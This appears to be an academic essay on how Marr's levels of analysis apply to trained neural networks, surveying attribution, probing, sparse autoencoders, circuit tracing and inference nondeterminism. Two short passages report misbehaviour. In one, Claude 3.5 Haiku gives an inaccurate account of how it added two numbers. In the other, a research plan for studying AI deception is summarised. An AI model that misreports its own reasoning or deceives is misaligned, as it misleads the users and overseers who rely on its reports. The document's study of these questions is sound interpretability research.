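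Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each input a share of the output, and the shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the output for a baseline input. This property is called completeness. Both methods are also linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

On the small network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the two methods disagree. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to (7, 4) and assigns 7 to a and −4 to b. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the output. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 7, and b then lowers it by 4. If b comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 4, and a then lowers it by 1. The averages are 3 for a and 0 for b. Both pairs add up to 3, as they should.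 But raising either input by one changes the output by exactly one, so it would be wrong to conclude from the SHAP result that b doesn't matter, or from the Integrated Gradients result that the output is more sensitive to a than to b.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, a complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This includes inferring how the output responds to small changes in the input, whether the model relies on irrelevant features, and what a person should change to get a different decision. The theorem does not show that these methods always fail, and it does not directly cover LIME, which in its usual form does not guarantee that the shares add up.

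They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. If a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have helped, the bank can enter the higher income and see the resulting score, without calculating what share of the original score to attribute to her income. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of answer for credit profiles.

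### Removing trees from a picture of a church

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare attribution methods to behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior by stimulus and response without referring to mental states. To answer a how-question, Zednik suggested looking for feature detectors inside the network. He counted a part of the network as a detector for a feature if it responds reliably when the feature is present, no other part responds in the same way, and it has a significant influence on the output.

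His example is a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which can produce realistic images of scenes that never existed. The networks in the study generated pictures of churches and their surroundings. The researchers looked for units, or clusters of units, whose activity matched something recognizable in the picture, such as trees. Switching the tree units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, without spoiling the rest of the image. The researchers also found units that caused ugly patches of texture, and turning those off improved the pictures.

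Zednik regarded identifying the units that make a network draw trees as close to a model answer to a how-question, since it gave the network's creator something to change. It could also answer a where-question if only a few units were responsible and each had its own place on a neuromorphic chip. He noted that, strictly speaking, these units generate features rather than detect them.

Intervening in this way gives better evidence than a heatmap because it shows that a state inside the network affects the output, but it reveals only part of the procedure. The two small networks from earlier, one with two intermediate neurons and one with three, each contain a neuron that holds a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. In both, this neuron meets all three of Zednik's conditions as a detector for "a is larger than b". But the neuron plays a different part in each network, so switching it off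 on the input (7, 4) makes the first return 0 and the second return −3. Someone who knew only that both networks had such a detector could not say how either computes its answer.

Zednik expected detectors to be hard to find in networks that spread their computation over many units. Davies and Khakzar add that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, as happened in the forty-neuron network described earlier. Very large models have millions of neurons, and researchers have no accepted way to tell which ones are worth studying.

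### Reading a running total

Diagnostic classifiers are meant for networks whose states are spread out in this way. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks to work out sums with nested brackets. They focused on a gated recurrent unit, which reads an expression one symbol at a time and stores its memory as 15 numbers.

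They considered two procedures that it might follow, and cited Marr's algorithmic level in explaining what they wanted to test. A recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished parts in memory. A cumulative procedure keeps a running total for the whole expression and tracks whether the next number should be added or subtracted. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two hold these values:

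| Just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

The cumulative procedure adds the 3 because two minus signs apply to it, one inside the bracket and one in front of the bracket. It subtracts the 7 because only the outer minus applies. Both procedures end at −1, so we can't tell from the answer which one the network uses. But after reading the 3, a network should hold −1 if it follows the recursive procedure and 6 if it follows the cumulative one.

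To find out, Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear model to predict these values from the network's 15 numbers. They chose a linear model, which can only add up weighted copies of the numbers, so that it would read the answer from the network instead of working it out itself. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct values for the cumulative procedure and 0.52 for the recursive procedure. The linear model also predicted whether the network was about to add or subtract, with at least 98% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine.

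Zednik reported that the cumulative procedure fit better, but did not report where the fit was poor. The fit was excellent when brackets piled up on the left of an expression and poor when they piled up on the right, although the right-hand kind should be easier for the cumulative procedure. The predicted totals also drifted smoothly from one symbol to the next, whereas the cumulative procedure's total changes abruptly at each number and then stays constant until the next. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy and may take in information more gradually.

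Zednik thought diagnostic classifiers were less useful than feature detectors in one respect. Diagnostic classifiers show that a network holds certain information, but they reveal little about where it is and don't show how to change the network's behavior. Researchers also have to propose the procedures a network might be following before they can test for them.

A more serious problem is that a value can be readable from a network that doesn't use it. The three-neuron network copies both its inputs into its intermediate list, so on inputs of zero or more a linear model can read a + b perfectly by adding the second and third entries, even though the network computes a difference and never uses the sum. Davies and Khakzar also warn that a powerful enough classifier can memorize the right answers whatever the network contains. Hupkes and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their classifier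 simple, and comparing two procedures made their test more informative than a single score would have been. But neither precaution shows that the network uses its running total. Showing that requires changing the total and checking whether the answer changes to match, which is the idea behind causal abstraction.

### Interpretable features without training

Sparse autoencoders are a newer way to find states that are spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activity of one layer as a combination of features from a very long list, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognizable thing, such as legal terminology. They usually have a language model describe each feature, then score the description by how well it identifies the text that activates the feature.

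Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-weights test on this technique in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three kinds of randomized or untrained copy, and on a control that gave a word new random input values each time it occurred. Feature descriptions scored near chance for the control, but in many settings they scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap between trained and random models was clear at the smallest sizes and narrowed at larger ones.

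One likely reason is that language is already sparse, since any given word or subject appears only now and then, and a random network passes on much of this sparsity. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, but it exists because the word was in the input. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activated each feature. In later layers of the trained model, features responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, while features in the random models kept responding to one word or a few. They argue that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained network, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing there.

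Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the tool rather than the network in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one experiment, they generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and checked how many of those features the autoencoders found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%.

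The other experiment used autoencoders trained on two real language models, with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to a random starting point. These restricted versions did almost as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretable descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting particular concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behavior through its features.

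The editing score matters most for Zednik's framework, because he treated the ability to intervene as the mark of a good answer to a how-question. A creator who only wants to change the model's behavior may be satisfied with features that began as random directions. But if those features work as well as fully learned ones, a successful edit does not show that they are the states the model itself uses.

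### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Some recent work tries to trace a whole procedure, not just single features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into something near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, where features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to an answer ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

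When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is a correct method that people learn at school, but the tracing found no sign of it. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from the explanations people write, and learned to do addition separately. More generally, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear whether the reasoning a model gives users matches what produced its output. A user who asks a chatbot how it works out a sum may therefore get a good explanation of how people add rather than how the model does.

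The traced account comes from a substitute model, in which the researchers replaced parts of the original with more readable sparse features that only approximate them. The doubts about sparse autoencoders therefore apply here too, although the researchers tested many of their diagrams by suppressing features in the real model and checking that the output changed as expected. They said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

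## Other proposals for applying Marr's levels to AI

Several other researchers have applied Marr's levels to machine learning since 2020. They use much the same names for the levels as Zednik but assign different things to them. Trained weights belong to the implementational level in some of these proposals and to the algorithmic level in another, and they hardly appear in the earliest. These differences arise partly because some researchers analyzed a method for training networks, while others analyzed networks after training.

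### A learning method on three levels

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) hoped the levels would help researchers argue more productively. Debates about whether deep learning can be "symbolic", or whether it is enough for general intelligence, seemed to them to keep repeating without resolution because participants started from different assumptions.

Their first example is DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible, which in a game means points. The Bellman equation expresses this goal mathematically by setting the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards, usually with a discount for later rewards.

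At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning, which uses the equation to correct estimates. Suppose moving the paddle left earns nothing now, the best next action is worth 10 points, and the discount is 10%. The move should then be worth 9 points, so if the system's estimate is 5, Q-learning raises it towards 9. SARSA, another algorithm, uses the value of the action the player actually takes next instead of the best one. For Hamrick and Mohamed, the implementational level includes the design of the neural network that produces the estimates, the program that adjusts its weights, and other software, such as a store of past moves from which the system learns.

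They use this analysis to clarify a common criticism of DQN. DQN can play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, but critics say it doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. This may be a complaint about the computational level. DQN was trained only to score points, so a critic who cares about discovering objects should want a different goal, whether or not the system uses deep learning. Or it may be a complaint about the implementational level, if the critic thinks neural networks represent separate objects badly. Defending neural networks will not satisfy a critic who wanted a different goal.

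The same approach helps with the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once. A common method is to search through possible routes using rules of thumb, which a programmer can write or a trained network can supply. The system may therefore be symbolic at one level and use deep learning at another. Hamrick and Mohamed think it is more useful to ask whether each level suits the goal than whether the system is symbolic or uses deep learning.

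Hamrick and Mohamed then apply the levels again to one component of DQN, the network that processes the screen image. Its goal is to turn an image into a compact representation of the objects in it, one that stays the same when the objects shift position. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, are one procedure for doing this, so they belong to the algorithmic level. The implementational level now covers hardware, such as whether to use one graphics processor or several. The network was at the implementational level when they analyzed DQN as a whole, but it moves to the algorithmic level when they analyze the network itself. This analysis also reveals a possible mismatch, since a component that ignores position is good for naming an object but not for locating it.

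Hamrick and Mohamed's analyses mention trained weights only once, as numbers that may not fit into a processor's memory. This makes sense for people deciding how to build a system, but a finished DQN no longer does any Q-learning. It calculates a value for each action from the screen and picks the highest, and neither analysis describes how its particular weights do that. Hamrick and Mohamed report no experiments. They offer a way to find out what two people disagree about, and they welcome disagreement with their own classifications because it exposes assumptions.

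### The levels of a trained network

Davies and Khakzar consider such analyses useful for questioning design decisions, but irrelevant to what a trained network represents and what procedure it has learned. They add that Hamrick and Mohamed discuss only algorithms at the algorithmic level, which should also cover representations. This isn't quite right, because in another of Hamrick and Mohamed's examples, a hospital tool that predicts when patients will get worse, that level includes how to encode the records, for instance whether to group measurements into six-hour blocks. But people choose these encodings, so the objection still holds for representations that a network learns.

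Davies and Khakzar divide Marr's algorithmic level in two to describe trained networks. Semantic interpretation is the study of which properties a network represents and uses, and algorithmic interpretation is the study of which operations it performs on them. This division is useful for the two small networks that compute a difference. They share a neuron but use it differently, so semantic interpretation of that neuron gives the same result for both, and only algorithmic interpretation can distinguish the networks.

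Diagnostic classifiers and sparse autoencoders are both semantic techniques, and their results can be less conclusive than they look. In amnesic probing, researchers remove from a layer everything that would let a linear classifier predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and then check whether the model's behavior changes. They found that a new classifier could often still predict the property from a later layer. The model must have kept the property in a form that the first classifier could not detect, so a small change in behavior would not prove that the model does not use it.

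Algorithmic interpretation looks for circuits, which are connected parts of a network that together carry out an operation. The induction circuit was one of the first that researchers found in a language model. When a sequence from earlier in a text appears again, this circuit determines whether the model should predict the same continuation. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, it leads the model to predict "ley".

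Davies and Khakzar's main contribution besides the division is an account of what each technique assumes. They point out that if removing either of two properties changes a model's behavior in the same way, the experiment can't show which one is responsible. They also noted in 2024 that, as far as they knew, researchers had only found circuits in full-size language models by specifying the algorithm in advance, so they could not discover one that nobody had thought of. This is less true now, because researchers have since traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku without first proposing a method of adding, and found one that people don't learn at school.

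### Recalling the capital of France

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies find a part of a network that affects some behavior but don't explain what the part does or how the network arrives at its output. They want explanations to cover four levels, including one that Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio listed in 1976 but later versions of the framework left out. They use this level for primitives, the basic operations and representations that make up the steps of an algorithm.

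Their running example is how a language model recalls facts. At the computational level, they define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The task is to fill the blank in an incomplete fact, such as (France, capital, blank), so that the result belongs to a fixed set of facts. An explanation at this level should also cover why a model has this capacity, and they suggest that it emerges in settings where people expect true answers, such as a chatbot's conversations with users.

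At the algorithmic level, they outline one possible procedure in which the model raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together, then combines the scores and picks the highest-scoring word. With made-up numbers, "France" might add 3 points each to Paris and Lyon, "capital" might add 2 each to Paris and Rome, and the combination might add 1 to Paris. If the model adds these up, Paris gets 6, Lyon 3 and Rome 2.

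The primitive that could raise the scores is a key-value pair, which consists of two vectors, or lists of numbers. The key detects a pattern in the input, and the value adds information associated with that pattern to the output. In the small networks from earlier, each row of the first matrix acts as a key and the matching column of the second matrix acts as its value. Transformers contain blocks of much the same form, called MLP layers. Vilas and colleagues propose these layers as the implementation of the primitive, although attention layers can also hold key-value pairs.

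This predicts that some rows of the first weight matrix in a middle layer should respond strongly to "France", and that the matching part of the second matrix should raise the scores of French things. Vilas and colleagues say that a prediction should differ from what one would expect of an untrained model. The studies of sparse autoencoders have since shown the value of this precaution. Vilas and colleagues also want researchers to ask how likely a test is to reveal that the proposed mechanism is absent.

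The levels constrain one another in this framework. If theoretical work shows that no transformer could compute a proposed function, the computational-level description must be wrong. Higher levels also constrain lower ones. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech processing, but they understood what each part did much better after someone proposed the steps by which speech is processed.

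Vilas and colleagues think something similar may explain a disappointing result about factual recall. Another research group found that locating a fact in certain MLP layers did not mean that changing those layers would edit the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers might have assigned these layers a more accurate role if they had first mapped a sequence of steps onto the network. They based their account of factual recall on earlier studies and ran no new experiments to test this conjecture.

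They also distinguish a behavior from the capacity behind it, since a model can give the right answers for an uninteresting reason. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review an example in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In a standard test of whether someone can track other people's beliefs, a person finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. But when a researcher made the bag transparent, it often didn't recognize that the person could see the popcorn. Other researchers then found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what the transparent bag implied. The model may have lacked knowledge about bags rather than any ability to track beliefs. Success on the original test alone would not have shown researchers which capacity to describe at the computational level.

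### Prompting a model and looking inside it

Two further proposals use the levels mainly to organize research methods. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) review techniques from neuroscience and consider what each could offer researchers who study trained networks. They assign careful studies of behavior to the computational level. The algorithmic level includes probes and comparisons of the activity patterns that different inputs produce. The implementational level includes finding the parts of a network that respond to a certain kind of input, and disabling or altering parts to see what happens.

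One proposal uses deception by AI systems to show how the questions change from level to level. At the computational level, researchers would have to define lying for an AI system and find out which inputs lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how a model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and whether one procedure underlies every kind of deception. At the implementational level, they would look for the circuits responsible and ask whether they are in one place or spread throughout the network.

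Zhonghao He and colleagues argue that most interpretability research so far has been about implementation and has neglected the computational level. Their proposal gives researchers a plan for studying deception, but no findings about it yet. They also recommend encoding models, which the field rarely uses. An encoding model predicts a layer's activity from the features researchers already know it contains. The activity it fails to predict measures how much they have yet to explain.

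Of these proposals, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) presents the most results, many from the team's own experiments. It places the training objective at the computational level. For a language model, that objective is mainly to predict the next word or part of a word. From this, the researchers predict, for example, that models will do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. They also compare models with an ideal solution, such as judgments that follow the rules of probability. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, so someone who gives rain a 60% chance should give no rain 40%. GPT-4's judgments about related events broke such rules systematically, much as people's judgments do.

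At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues infer representations and processes from behavior, as cognitive psychologists do. People who have to take in a red square and a blue circle at the same time sometimes report a red circle. Models that process both images and text make similar mistakes, more often when the objects share more features. Ku and colleagues conclude that these models probably process several objects at once and represent them by combining shared features such as color and shape.

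Other experiments at this level asked models for associations and comparisons. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 warned against stereotypes. When asked to match words with "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave home and wedding to Julia and office and salary to Ben. In another experiment, GPT-3 rated the similarity of pairs of musical notes. Its ratings fell as the notes got farther apart but rose again at an octave, as people's do.

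Ku et al. reserve the implementational level for work inside the network, including circuits, sparse autoencoders and interventions on neurons. This largely puts prompting studies and mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, on different levels. The division has a practical basis, since companies keep the weights of many leading models secret and outsiders often can study only behavior. But it sorts studies by the evidence they use, whereas Marr's levels sort them by the question they address. He et al. put sparse autoencoders and the geometry of neural activity on the algorithmic level, because they are evidence of what a network represents. This seems better, because looking inside a network can help answer an algorithmic question. For example, the researchers who looked for a running total inside a network that did sums wanted to know which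 of two procedures it followed.

Behavior can also provide evidence about a model's algorithm, but only when different algorithms produce different outputs. For the two small networks, the outputs can differ only when an input is negative. The errors with colored shapes are useful evidence because a model that handled one object at a time should make fewer of them.

The musical notes are weaker evidence. GPT-3 was trained only on text, which presumably included descriptions of octaves, so its ratings may reflect what people write about pitch and reveal little about how the model works internally. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by the method taught in school but used a different one. The experiments also used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced, and He and colleagues warn that behavioral results from one model may not hold for another.

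### Where each proposal puts the weights

In one paragraph of their review, Keller and Eisenmann apply all three levels to language models. They treat computer hardware as the physical medium and the series of matrix multiplications as the algorithm. According to the review, people tend to think they know the problem too, because they specify it as the training objective. But the review says researchers can't predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, the training data and the architecture. Keller and Eisenmann don't explicitly assign the weights to a level, but the matrices being multiplied contain them.

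| Proposal | What it analyzes | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementational level | Where the trained weights go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed, DQN | A training method | Maximizing reward | Q-learning | Network architecture, optimizer and other software | Not stated, but the network is on the implementational level |
| Hamrick and Mohamed, vision network | A type of network | Representing objects wherever they are in the image | Convolutional network | Processors and memory | Mentioned only as something that may not fit in memory |
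| Vilas and colleagues | One capacity of a trained network | A formal definition of the task, and why the capacity exists | Steps, with primitives on a separate level below | The parts of the network that carry out the primitives | Implementational |
| He and colleagues | Methods for studying trained networks | Behavior and its function | Representations and the steps that use them | Neurons, attention heads, weights and layers | Implementational |
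| Davies and Khakzar | A trained network | The goal, as a mapping from inputs to outputs | Learned representations and learned operations | Physical or software medium | Not stated, but they study circuits made of weights at the algorithmic level |
| Ku and colleagues | A trained language model | The training objective and the ideal solution | Representations and processes inferred from behavior | Units, circuits and their activity | Implementational |
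| Keller and Eisenmann | A trained language model | The training objective | Matrix multiplications | Computer hardware | Algorithmic, by implication |

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each proposal analyzes. In an account of Q-learning, the weights are what the method produces, and they keep changing until training ends. In an account of a finished network, they are fixed and account for most of what distinguishes it from other networks with the same design. A researcher can therefore accept Q-learning as DQN's algorithm during training and still ask what algorithm the trained player follows. (Poggio later suggested adding learning as a level of its own.)

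The computational level changes in the same way. He and colleagues discuss image classifiers that rely more on texture than on shape, so a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin may mislead them. One could describe such a network as having the goal of recognizing objects and an algorithm that looks for textures, which gives it the same goal as human vision but a different algorithm. One could also say that its goal is to recognize objects by their texture, in which case it already differs from human vision at the computational level.

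He and colleagues think that researchers may be justified in choosing either description. The choice depends largely on whether they start from training or from the finished network. The developers wanted the network to recognize objects, but the trained network recognizes them by texture. Ku and colleagues combine the two starting points by placing the training objective at the computational level and the finished network at the other two. This needs care, because their own evidence shows that GPT-4's probability judgments differ from the ideal solution, so describing the ideal solution does not describe what the model computes.

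Proposals can differ even when they analyze the same kind of object. Ku and colleagues analyze trained language models, as do Keller and Eisenmann, and both groups connect the computational level with the training objective. Yet they put the weights on different levels because they disagree about what counts as the physical medium. Ku and colleagues compare models with brains, so they treat artificial neurons and their connections as the counterpart of nerve cells. Vilas and colleagues do the same when they call the network a virtual substrate. Keller and Eisenmann treat the model as a program, so the medium is the computer that runs it, like the wires and transistors in Marr's cash register.

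Two of the groups that put weights on the implementational level admit that its boundary with the algorithmic level is unclear. He et al. note that biological neurons are complex enough to carry out a given algorithm in many ways, and that the distinction may be weaker in artificial networks because their neurons are so simple. Ku et al. write that neural networks blur the line between the two levels, so some explanations may belong partly to both. A claim to have explained a language model "at the implementation level" could therefore refer to a circuit of artificial neurons or to the chips in a data center, and a description of the chips would be the same for any other model that ran on them.

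## Which level a matrix-by-matrix description occupies

The level at which we place a description of a network's matrices affects what we can claim to know about the network. If the matrices already describe the network's algorithm, anyone who has the weights has answered Zednik's how-question, and researchers who look inside networks have little left to find. If the matrices describe only the medium in which the algorithm runs, someone can have all the weights and still not know the algorithm. There is a case for each of Marr's three levels, and for the view that the right level depends on what one wants to explain.

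### Weights in the place of neurons

The case for the implementational level rests on Ku and colleagues' comparison with the brain. Under that comparison, a list of weights is like a complete map of a brain's connections, which most neuroscientists would put at Marr's lowest level.

Psychologists argued in 1985, when networks were tiny, about which level a network model occupies. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model of human memory that spreads each memory over many units. Donald Broadbent accepted that memory probably works like this but thought it made no difference to psychology. According to Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, he held that distributed storage was a claim about physiology, at the implementational level, while psychological theories belonged at the computational level. According to McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's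 Three Levels*, he placed the standard theories at the algorithmic level instead. In both accounts, he placed the network at the implementational level.

Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out a level. Their network specified how people represent, store and retrieve information, which put it at the algorithmic level. It therefore competed with other theories of memory, such as the logogen model, in which each word has its own detector. Broadbent had pointed out that distributed storage can't compute anything that localized storage can't. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that this makes the two equivalent only at the computational level. Two methods of sorting a list give the same result, but one may take much longer as the list grows. Psychologists care about such differences because their evidence consists largely of how long people take and which problems they find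 hard.

Other critics compared the two kinds of theory to programming languages. The logogen model would be a program in Pascal, which people can read fairly easily, and the network would be the assembly code, the list of elementary instructions into which a compiler translates it. They saw little reason to study the assembly code. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this comparison misleading, because the two versions are sure to match only if someone wrote the Pascal program first and then compiled it. Compilers produce only a small fraction of the possible assembly programs, and a program written directly in assembly code may have no exact counterpart in Pascal.

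A language model's weights come from training, not from compiling a readable program. Calling the matrices an implementation assumes that they implement something definite, but there may only be descriptions that fit approximately. Rumelhart and McClelland expected descriptions of memory to be approximate in this way. In a logogen theory, a word has a whole number of logogens, but a network can have the equivalent of half a logogen. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that theories with whole logogens related to theirs roughly as Newtonian mechanics relates to quantum theory, as an approximation that is easier to use but sometimes fails.

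The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn revived the implementational reading in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argue that thought depends on symbols with parts that can be recombined, since anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. They believe that networks without such symbols cannot explain this ability, and that networks are best understood as a theory of how a brain might run a system that has them.

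Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) test claims that seem to favor networks as theories of the mind by asking whether those claims are also true of an ordinary computer's circuits. Networks do many things at once, but so do the circuits of a VAX, a common computer of the time, even while it runs a sequential program. A VAX is also literally a network that passes excitation between elements that switch at a threshold. Some remarks about language models fail the same test. A language model multiplies huge numbers of values in parallel, but so does a graphics card drawing a video game.

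Fodor and Pylyshyn place a network model at the implementational level or treat it as a theory about the mind depending on whether it says what its units represent. They discuss a network model of the Necker cube in which each unit is labeled with a feature of one of the two ways of seeing the cube. Units support others for the same reading and suppress those for the rival reading. Because of the labels, they consider this model a theory about the mind, which has to compete with other such theories.

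By this standard, a matrix-by-matrix description falls below the cognitive level because it has no labels. If someone printed the weights of the Necker network without saying what the units stood for, the same numbers could describe two alliances of rival companies. I think this is the best argument for the implementational answer, but it shows only that the matrices are below the cognitive level, not that they describe anything physical. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves say that units may be mathematical entities with no identifiable location in the brain, and that spreading a representation over many units protects it against physical damage only if the brain spreads it out too. Similarly, one memory chip can hold the weights of thousands of artificial neurons, and you can't tell from the matrices which neurons' weights would be lost if the chip failed.

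### Eighty answers from one set of weights

The gap between the matrices and the hardware can be seen when people use language models. A model scores every possible next word or part of a word. The program running it usually picks at random, favoring high scores, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the highest. The matrices determine the scores, so at this setting the same prompt should always get the same answer, but it often doesn't. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a model from the Qwen3 family produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero.

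Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this partly to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and runs the three-neuron network from earlier on the input (1000, 4). The correct answer is 996. The intermediate values are 996, 1000 and 4, and the output weights are 2, −1 and 1. Twice 996 is 1992, which the machine stores as 1990. If it then subtracts 1000 and adds 4, it gets 994. If it adds the 4 first, it gets 1994, stores that as 1990, and gets 990 after subtracting. The matrix specifies which numbers to add but not in which order, because the order makes no difference with exact numbers.

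Thinking Machines Lab found that the answers varied because the number of requests a server handles together changes. This number, the batch size, depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. It affects how the graphics processor divides each sum among its cores, and so the order in which it adds. A common explanation had been that the cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when a processor repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit.

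In one test, the processor multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, alone and then in a batch with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. They were large numbers, each the sum of 4,096 products that could be as big as a million. Differences in real models are usually tiny, but they matter when two words have almost the same score. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), rounding changes the chosen word from "eggs" to "butter", and the rest of the text may then change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that outputs at temperature zero depended on the combination. Storing numbers in 32 bits, instead of the more usual 16, removed almost all the variation in the probability of the top-ranked word.

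Programmers can also make the processor add in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 Qwen3 answers were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% from this approach, compared with 61.5% for the original version from Thinking Machines Lab.

The weights never changed in these experiments. The answers varied because of things the matrices leave out, including the number format, how the work was divided among the cores, and the number of other customers. This is strong evidence against putting the matrices at the hardware level. Adding the rounding rules and the order of every addition would make the description predict the output to the last bit, but only for one combination of hardware and software. Two companies running the same published weights on different chips would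 then need different descriptions, even though almost everyone would say they were running the same network.

### The forward pass as a procedure

The obvious alternative is to place a matrix-by-matrix description at the algorithmic level, because a forward pass is a step-by-step procedure. A person can carry it out with a pencil, much as Marr's child adds by the same method as the cash register. The description also gives some of the information Rumelhart and McClelland wanted from an algorithm, such as how much work the method takes. For each input, the six-weight network needs six multiplications and the three-neuron network needs nine, although both give the same output for every pair of grocery prices.

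Davies and Khakzar grant that one can apply Marr's levels to a trained network in this way, but they call the application trivial. Without interpretation, one can only point to the network's intermediate values as its representations and to the forward pass as its algorithm. That leaves open which properties those values represent and what procedure the network has learned.

One reason to think that a matrix-by-matrix description falls short of Marr's algorithmic level is that the same kind of description is just as true of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Another is that the algorithmic level pairs a procedure with a representation, and the matrices give only the procedure. The digits 100101 mean 37 in binary and 100,101 in decimal, and a person who saw only the digits could not tell which number a machine was holding. She might work it out by watching when the machine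 carries. The matrices likewise contain evidence about what a network's intermediate values represent, but finding it takes further analysis.

The matrices are also more specific than an algorithm should be. Swapping the two neurons of the six-weight network changes the first matrix but not the method. The neurons in a layer of forty can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. In a network with rectifiers, doubling all the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Few people would say that each of these networks follows its own algorithm, just as renaming a program's variables doesn't give it a new algorithm.

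It is still correct to call the forward pass an algorithm, but that description can be too trivial to serve as the whole explanation. How serious this objection is depends on the network. The forward pass is close to a full explanation of a network with six weights, but a network with more weights takes substantial work to interpret, as did a small one trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

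### The function without the reason

The matrices and formulas together determine the network's input-output function f. At best, they cover half of Marr's computational level, because they give what the network computes but not why. Bechtel and Shagrir complain that most of Marr's commentators also leave out why the function is computed. The philosopher Frances Egan would presumably mind this omission less, because she takes the computational level to consist mainly of the mathematical function.

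Even on the question of what a network computes, a matrix-by-matrix description determines the function without stating it. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can always force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer from them. Finding the function's value for an input requires running the network, and there are too many inputs to run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts. A useful answer would be much shorter, such as "it returns the absolute difference", and someone has to find it.

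The description also contains too much detail for a computational-level account. Such an account should be the same for any two systems that compute the same function, but reordering the neurons changes the matrices without changing f.

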